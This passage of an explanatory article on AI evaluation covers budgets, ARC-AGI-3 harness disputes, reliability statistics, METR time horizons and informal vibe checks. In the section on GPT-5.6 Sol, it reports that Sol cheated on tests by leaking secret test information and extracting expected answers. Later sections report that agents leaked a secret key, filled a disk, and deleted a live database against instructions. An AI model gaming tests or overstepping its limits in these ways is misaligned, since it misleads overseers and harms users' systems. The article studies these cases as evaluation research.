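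Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues, all affiliated with AISI, compared the usual published budget for each of five benchmarks with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
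| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the coding benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets that testers already give agents there. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving within a small budget. AISI suggests that extra work helps most when an agent can check its own results, for example by running code or trying out an attack, which it can't do with an answer to a medical question.

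### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, the player gets no instructions and has to explore, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's own developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long conversations. The highest scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they came from different levels of reasoning effort, as the table in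 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes clear. These are four of the six levels, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

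Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort, and it cost less. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so chance may have contributed to oddities such as the low score at low effort.

According to ARC Prize, the 62.7% score indicates how Astra compares with other models when they all use the same plain interface, while the 99.9% score indicates how well it performs with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize says a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, should be able to solve the games through the plain interface. It did not conclude from either score that Astra is AGI.

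OpenAI regards the second setup as the realistic one. It made the same argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

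OpenAI has a good point about use, because both settings are ordinary features that any customer can switch on. Neither is specific to these games, unlike the hand-built harness that failed in an unfamiliar environment. A company that plans to use Astra with those features would learn little from a test without them. But ARC Prize is right that scores obtained with them are a poor basis for ranking Astra against models that didn't have the equivalent.

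OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the news site had repeated the comparison with Sol in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is harder to judge from the table, since TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

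ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness that let it write and run code. Astra built a maze solver for one game and search programs for others. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

### Reporting how hard the tester tried

A sceptic might say that best effort isn't a test condition at all, because teams differ in skill, so their results aren't comparable, and any team could always try for another week. It is also open to abuse. TNW reports that, after the Astra launch, Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five published metrics. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, was more charitable. He said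 that details of a test often change in the last hours before a launch, and that companies should say what they changed.

If a model succeeds in a best-effort test, that proves it can do the task, however much work the tester put in. If it fails, readers need to know how much work that was, because a failure never proves that the model can't do the task.

The most useful thing to publish is a curve of success against budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, which lets a best-effort test double as a fair comparison. They also measure how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget, or cap:

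g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the success rate in percentage points at a given budget. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts with 25 million tokens and 33% with 50 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in budget. That tester stopped too early to have found a limit. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as weak remaining growth.

A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but the cause may be a bad harness. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", above which a larger budget no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. When it published results from its simulated networks, AISI gave the number of runs and the token limits for each model, and said it expected further gains with more computing power. It also explained that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment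 because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test did not show what it could do with the equipment.

The tester must also decide how much effort is enough, which in a safety evaluation depends on the attacker of concern. AISI varies its elicitation to match the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. A test using a few hundred dollars and some standard tools may be fair for a lone criminal, but a hostile government could spend far more than any tester.

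*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that they tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, and should halt development where the defence is inadequate. It acknowledges that many of these assumptions cannot yet be justified well. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore stop a lot of work. Stating the assumptions is much easier. For example, the developer of the coding agent could report that it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with refusal training removed, along with the tokens each attempt could use, the tools the agent had, how many setups the developer tried first, and whether the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out.

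## Scoring: averages, reliability and worst cases

The developer's coding agent broke into the simulated network in 3 of 40 attempts, or 7.5% of the time. A real attacker can try repeatedly, and if every attempt has a 7.5% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 79% chance of getting in at least once. But a security firm that wanted the agent to break into a test network every night for a week would have almost no chance of seven successes in a row. These figures all come from the same 40 attempts, and the right one to report depends on what the reader wants to know.

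### Average, at least once, every time

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds in one attempt at a task, and k the number of attempts.

- Average accuracy is the share of all attempts that succeed. It estimates p, averaged over the tasks in the test.
- The probability of success at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The model fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case it succeeds at least once. AI researchers call this score pass@k.
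- The probability of success every time is p^k, because the model has to succeed in each of the k attempts. Researchers write this score as pass^k.

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that the attempts are independent, so that p stays the same whatever happened in earlier attempts. This is roughly true if the tester starts each attempt from a fresh copy of the task, but not if the agent keeps notes on what went wrong or a faulty server spoils several runs together. Real attackers' attempts aren't fully independent either, because attackers learn from failures, which raises p, and may alert the defenders, which lowers it.

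Average accuracy is best for comparing models, since it uses every attempt and is easy to interpret. For misuse by a persistent attacker, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters more, because the attacker needs only one success and can usually recognize it. The chance that every attempt succeeds matters for unattended use, where nobody checks the work before it takes effect.

### Two models that swap places

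Suppose a tester gives two models the same large set of items. Model A has an 80% chance of solving any item on any attempt. Model B always solves 85% of the items and never solves the rest. (Both models are invented.)

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 33% | 85% |
| At least one success in five attempts | over 99% | 85% |

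Model B is the better product for unattended work because it has a higher average and solves a much larger share of the items every time. But if the items are steps in an attack, model A is the greater misuse risk, which a safety team would miss if it looked only at the average. Someone willing to try five times can get model A to do almost any of the items, whereas with model B they would be stuck on 15% of them however often they tried.

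Model B's failures are also easier to manage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks or on different tasks each time, and that people can address the failures specifically only when the set is fixed. A firm could give those tasks to a person if it can recognise them in advance.

The tester cannot work out the lower rows of the table from the averages. Putting model B's 85% into the formulas would give 44% for five successes in five and 99.99% for at least one, but the true figure is 85% for both. The formulas apply to one item at a time, and model B's p is either 0 or 1 depending on the item. Whenever some items are harder than others, using the overall average makes a model look less consistent than it is and repeated attempts look more useful than they are. The tester therefore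 has to run each item several times and calculate the scores item by item.

The developer's 79% has this weakness, because the agent's chance of breaking into a different network could be anything from zero upwards. Even for the same network, 3 successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 20%, so the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

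Real models fall between A and B. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### These questions, or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a test's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all items like them. The best estimates of the two may be nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs.

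Imagine a test with n items and K runs of each. Chance affects the result in two ways. The model may do better or worse on an item from one run to the next, and the tester may have picked an unusually easy or hard set of items. For generalized accuracy, the variance of the estimate is

(between-item variance) / n + (within-item variance) / (nK).

Between-item variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from item to item, and within-item variance measures how much its results differ when it repeats the same item. For benchmark accuracy, the between-item term disappears because the items are fixed rather than randomly chosen.

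Model B gets identical results every time it takes a 500-item test, so one run gives its benchmark accuracy exactly. But a different 500 items might include more or fewer that it can't solve, so the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.6 points. More runs on the same items would not reduce this error. Model A is equally likely to solve every item, so the only source of error is its inconsistency between runs. Five runs per item would cut its standard error from 1.8 points to 0.8.

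Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, this is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. In NIST's test, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, an evaluator could correctly report that one model beat the other on the benchmark, but a buyer would have no good evidence that it would do better on other questions.

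The 95% interval for the buyer's seven-point lead in generalized accuracy would be about 1 to 13 points if the two agents' results were independent. Both agents worked on the same bugs, so comparing them bug by bug would probably narrow the interval.

Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Roughly, the method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. It gave narrower intervals than simple averaging but required extra assumptions about the data. It can also help identify odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty for models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned.

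The same analysis can separate tasks on which models behave like A from tasks on which they behave like B. NIST compares two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which models averaged roughly 83%. One set contains word problems about small tables, and in the other, models judge whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions, as model B's do. On the logical arguments, they were closer to model A.

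These variances help evaluators decide how to spend a testing budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against cost. With enough money for 500 runs, the buyer could test 500 bugs once each or 100 bugs five times each. Testing 500 bugs would give him a better estimate of average accuracy, unless every bug were equally hard for the agent, in which case both estimates would be equally good. But he can't tell whether an agent is consistent without testing some bugs more than once, so he might test most bugs once and a random sample of 50 several times.

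Sometimes people can recognise in advance which tasks an agent is bad at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. In a separate breakdown by type of task, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. A single average would be a poor guide to what to delegate, whether a researcher monitors training runs or writes serving code.

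### How consistent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure consistency separately from accuracy. It tests 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline. The paper uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

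Each agent did every task five times. For models that allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. They measured consistency of outcome as

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. An agent that failed everything would therefore be perfectly consistent. With enough runs, model B would score 1 and model A 0.36. With only five runs per item, chance would tend to push model A's score up to about 0.49, so small differences between agents on this measure are hard to interpret.

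Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all the models, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action between runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Rabanser and colleagues treated consistency as one part of reliability. They also tested whether agents coped with faults and changes in wording, and whether an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Most agents coped well with tool errors, which the testers introduced with a probability of 20%, but many did worse when the testers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. But on GAIA they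 were no better than older models at telling which of their answers were wrong, so someone who checked only the answers an agent was unsure about would still miss many errors.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. This is limited evidence about agents in general, because it comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, and the overall reliability score depends on how one combines its parts. The finding about repeated runs is more robust because it doesn't depend on that choice.

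Even a highly accurate agent can be unreliable over many jobs. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each job has only a 37% chance of completing 100 jobs without an error. This problem should shrink as models improve, but only a model that never fails would eliminate it. The errors may not matter much when someone reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

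### The 50% and 80% time horizons

The choice of success rate greatly affects the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a 50% success rate. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon.

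Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, the longest METR had measured, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The fitted curve gives a sense of how short the tasks would have to be. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon of 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Those lengths are about 3.4 doublings apart, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by roughly a third. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reaches at a task length of about seven seconds. That figure is an extrapolation,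 since it lies far from most of the data.

METR has found similar growth in the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam disputes that this describes real work. He argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. The two claims are compatible because METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs and have automatic checks. The 80% horizon on someone's own kind of work is more useful than either trend for deciding what to delegate.

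Recent models have made even the 50% horizon hard to estimate. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so they put only a weak upper limit on the estimate. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### Cheating and the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

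The difficulty was much worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it cheated. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

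METR calculated the 50% horizon with three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | Not given |

It makes sense for a buyer to count cheating as failure. If an agent makes the tests pass without fixing the bug, the buyer is worse off than if it had reported failure, because he may not find out until later that the bug is still there. But this rule can underestimate a model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating.

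Leaving out the cheating attempts can bias the result, because a model probably has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds hard, so the remaining tasks may be the ones it is good at. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for software work it did not do. A safety team might still care about the cheating, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some of the skills an attacker needs. The team would do better to count these exploits separately than to convert them into hours of programming.

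METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The figures depended too heavily on which cheating METR detected and how it treated those cases. METR also considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours, and the 270-hour figure is far above that. The wording of the prompts may also have affected how often Sol cheated. METR instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

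METR has since released new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that no program can score. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and found none of them useful.

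### Partial credit

On long tasks, the tester also has to decide how to score work that is mostly right. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours. For each task, the scoring program checks an average of 27 things in the final state of the computer. The benchmark has two scores. One is the share of tasks on which the agent got everything right, and the other gives partial credit.

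These are the results for the three agents that could perform several actions per step. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average with partial credit | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | about $195 |

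Opus 4.7 completed only five or six more of the 108 tasks than GPT-5.5, which was ahead on partial credit by a margin too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 therefore got about as much done overall but finished fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 scored best on both measures and cost almost twice as much per completed task as the others.

Full completion is a strict standard because it works like p^k within a single task. An agent that had a 97.5% chance of passing each of 27 independent checks would complete only about half its tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* introduced partial credit because it can reveal progress that completion rates miss. Partial credit is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is improving, and it may be useful to a user who plans to finish the job herself, if she can find the remaining errors quickly. Someone who wants to hand over expense claims without checking them needs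 the completion rate, since a claim with one wrong account number may be returned.

Partial credit also gives agents more ways to earn points they don't deserve. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a possible task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the scoring program checked only the places along the way, an agent could score well with a driving route. *OSWorld 2.0* reports checks for such loopholes, and for correct answers that the program would reject over harmless differences in format.

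### Failures too rare to see

Testers often want to know whether a model has a serious flaw, and whether they would have noticed it. If a flaw appears in a fraction r of uses, the chance that a single trial misses it is 1 − r. The chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

This is the formula for success at least once, with a failure in place of a success.

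| How often the flaw appears | Chance of seeing it in 20 trials | Chance of seeing it in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 uses | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 64% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 26% |

Twenty trials are enough to find a flaw that would annoy users every day, but they will usually miss one that appears once in 100 uses. Even 300 trials will probably miss one that appears once in 1,000. A flaw that rare can still matter. If the buyer's 400 programmers each used the agent ten times a day, together they would run into it about four times a day.

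The same formula can also estimate how high the failure rate could be when a tester has run n trials and seen no failures. She sets (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 to find the rate r at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. The true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

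After 20 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 15% (14% by the exact formula). After 300, it could be as high as 1%. These limits assume that the trials are a fair sample of the uses that matter and that the tester recognises failures. A tester who tried 300 variations on one harmless request would learn very little about other requests.

Under the rule, strict safety targets take a very large number of trials to test. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a target nobody could test directly.

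### How bad the failures are

Counting failures is not enough when some are much worse than others. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a software project but leaked a secret key that was in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. A score for completing the task would not reveal either problem, so *OSWorld 2.0* checks for some side effects separately.

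Rabanser and colleagues measure safety in customer service by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, and subtracting the result from 1. They assign a severity of 0.25 to minor violations, 0.5 to moderate ones and 1 to serious ones. An agent that makes a minor error in 4% of cases would score 0.99, and so would an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of cases. Most firms would prefer the agent with minor errors, but they couldn't identify it from the score alone.

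Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and report frequency and severity separately. The Princeton comment to NIST, which draws on the same research, recommends that evaluators publish the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. Following this advice, the buyer would list the most damaging things each agent did in his 500 tests and note how he looked for them.

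Even a complete list covers only the failures that happened during the test. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. A firm would need thousands of clean trials to be confident that an agent would do this less than once in a thousand runs. It could protect itself better and sooner by not giving the agent permission to delete the database.

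## How people carry out informal checks

Like most people who carry out an informal check, the engineer who tried the coding agent on six bugs chose a task, worded it as she liked, read the output and judged it. She calculated none of these scores. Many testers also give the same task to a rival model and compare the two answers. Testers may never have stated their criteria, even to themselves.

### What users do

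Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through social media, to find out how common this is. Of these, 47% called themselves experts in AI or machine learning, and another 47% had a technical background such as engineering or data science. 92% used AI tools every day, so their answers may not apply to people who use whichever assistant their employer bought.

Of those who answered, 82% had vibe-tested a model and another 14% weren't sure. These were their usual methods:

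| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 73% |
| Compare answers from different models | 65% |
| Check tone, style or personality | 49% |
| Give vague instructions on purpose | 45% |
| Use a small set of personal test prompts | 39% |
| Run the same prompt again | 39% |

About half made up their prompts as they went along, and only 10% had a consistent set. When they judged the answers, 92% cared about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about whether the answer fitted the way they worked.

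Of the users surveyed, 86% said a model had at least once felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, though the question did not ask how often. When they rated how closely their impressions matched published results, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely), half chose 5 or 6 and nobody chose 1. These users seem to find benchmarks roughly right most of the time and badly wrong occasionally. They thought benchmarks were worst at measuring how well a model fitted their work, followed by its style and its handling of vague requests.

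Some people publish their informal checks. Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons, half of them YouTube reviews and the rest Reddit threads, blog posts and news articles. Each one named a model, described at least one task the reviewer had set, and gave a judgement in words. The researchers used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out and label the individual tests, then corrected the results by hand. They selected the comparisons for variety, so the collection illustrates the kinds of check people do but not how common each kind is.

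The survey and the collection yielded a list of seven ways testers vary the task and eleven aspects of how they judge the answers. A tester can make a task longer, set it in her own field, leave out details to see what the model assumes, or require a strict format. She can then judge whether the answer is correct, how tiring it is to read, whether she can paste it straight into her work, and whether the model followed her instructions.

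For example, a reviewer for the consumer technology site Tom's Guide asked two models to explain a concept through cooking, for people with no technical background, and praised the answers for being intuitive, methodical or familiar. Another reviewer could run the same prompt, agree that both answers were correct, and prefer the other model because its answer was shorter.

### Rewriting the prompt can change the winner

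Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether adapting the task to the user could change which of two models did better. They took 100 short Python problems from each of two coding benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem the way each user might phrase it.

In both the beginner's and the advanced developer's versions of one problem, the user wants the same function, which checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit position. The beginner says she is learning Python for a statistics course and asks for a plain-language explanation before each piece of code and a few small experiments to try afterwards. The advanced developer asks for the final code and a very brief note on how it works, with no other commentary.

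Any change of wording might affect a model's answer, so the researchers also tested neutral paraphrases as a control. These might only add a phrase such as "Perform the following task:", without any information about the user.

Two models answered every version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, that answer won. If both or neither passed, other language models judged the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, giving more weight to the qualities that user cared about. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, because judges can favour an answer because of its position.

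The table gives the share of MBPP+ comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| User | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Neutral paraphrases made almost no difference. Personalised prompts changed GPT-5.1's heavy loss to a clear win with the beginner and a narrow win with the intermediate learner, and removed most of its lead with the advanced developer.

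Both models solved more than 90% of the original problems, so the difference came mainly from style. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short answer and stop, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length. On the original prompts, which don't mention explanations, the beginner did better with GPT-OSS-20B because it explained anyway. Once her prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 supplied them too. The original prompts therefore tested the models' default styles, while the personalised ones tested how well each model adapted to a request. The second test is more useful to someone who always tells a model what she wants.

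The personalised prompts were much longer, which could have caused the change by itself. To check, the researchers added only one to three words, such as "simple" for the beginner or "efficient" for the developer. GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 3% to 16% with the beginner and fell from 91% to 84% with the developer. These changes are small but in the same direction as before, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

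A bigger worry is that two of the three judges for this pair were the models being compared, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. When only the third judge is counted, GPT-5.1 still won 72% of the personalised comparisons with the beginner but only 40% with the advanced developer, so the preferred model still reversed. The size of the effect evidently depends on the judge. It also depends on the models, since personalised prompts changed the results much less in a comparison between two Qwen models of different sizes.

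Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to judge a sample of 32 comparisons. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the language models 89% of the time. On the personalised prompts, they agreed with the language models only 50% of the time and with each other 40% of the time. Some said they had skimmed the longer answers. The sample included just eight personalised comparisons, and the researchers call the results on these inconclusive. They add that the difficulty of the task doesn't rule out a shared bias among the language models.

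Rewriting a task for a particular user can change which answer a language model prefers. It may well change which answer people prefer too, and the survey gives some reason to expect this, but the experiment has not shown it.

### From reactions to written criteria

Product teams have reason to work out what their impressions consist of, because they have to share them with colleagues and repeat the check later. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and 12 began with a vibe check. Only three could explain at all clearly what they did during one. Others spoke of a gut feeling.

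One of the three deliberately showed his team a flawed prototype so that they would see the errors for themselves and start thinking about how to prevent them. This aim differs from choosing a model, and a polished demonstration would have served it badly.

A designer working on a creative-writing assistant had the most orderly method. In a huge spreadsheet, she ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters. She marked each line out of ten, asking herself whether it would sound like a real person if she said it aloud and whether it sounded like the character she heard in her head. At the end she looked at which prompt had done best. She still described her method as based on vibes. With the spreadsheet, she applied her taste to every prompt in the same way and had a record of the results, but the marks were still her opinion.

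A researcher at an educational company went further. Whenever he liked or disliked something the system wrote, he tried to work out why and added the reason to a list of "quality markers". He gave the list to a language model as criteria for assessing new material. He found the passages it picked out as strong or weak more useful than its numerical scores, and he made the final decision himself. The engineer could similarly write down "changes nothing I didn't ask it to change" and check the next agent against it.

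Informal checks can also help a team design a formal one. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement started by typing in prompts to learn what to look for in the answers. He then generated many more answers with different models, prompts and settings, put them in a spreadsheet and asked the intended users to rate them. With a fixed set of answers and several raters, the evaluation was now mostly formal, though the choice of what to rate still came from his original vibe check.

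Most of the teams hadn't got this far. Several said their evaluations were unsystematic and that they hoped to formalise them later. Even a team with written criteria may not know what to change after a bad result, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

They argue that researchers are wrong to treat manual checks as a stopgap until better metrics exist. In their view, teams need these checks because a product's output varies, often has no single right answer, and has to suit a particular setting. Most of their interviewees lacked dedicated evaluation staff, so a shortage of resources may explain some of the manual checking. It can't be the only reason, because a study they cite found that Microsoft teams spent about three-quarters of their effort on manual testing. Neither study shows how many of those manual checks a good automated test could have replaced.

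Relying on the team's own impressions is risky because users may have different ones. A researcher on an in-car voice assistant described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the system had done exactly what she wanted.

### Asking a crowd

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, collects the impressions of a very large number of people. A visitor types in any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors choose both the prompt and the criteria, so each vote is a small informal check. The site then uses a fixed method to turn the votes into a ranking.

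A simple share of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players in games and sport. It gives each model a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. It can compare two models without a direct match between them, as long as a chain of other matches connects them. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

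A ranking of this kind doesn't explain why people prefer one model to another. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, ranked close to the best commercial models on Arena even though models such as GPT-4 often beat it on other tests. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, looked for the reason with an automated method:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes ways in which the two models differ, such as "formal to friendly".
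2. Two cheaper language models score every pair on each of these scales: 1 if model A is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no clear difference.
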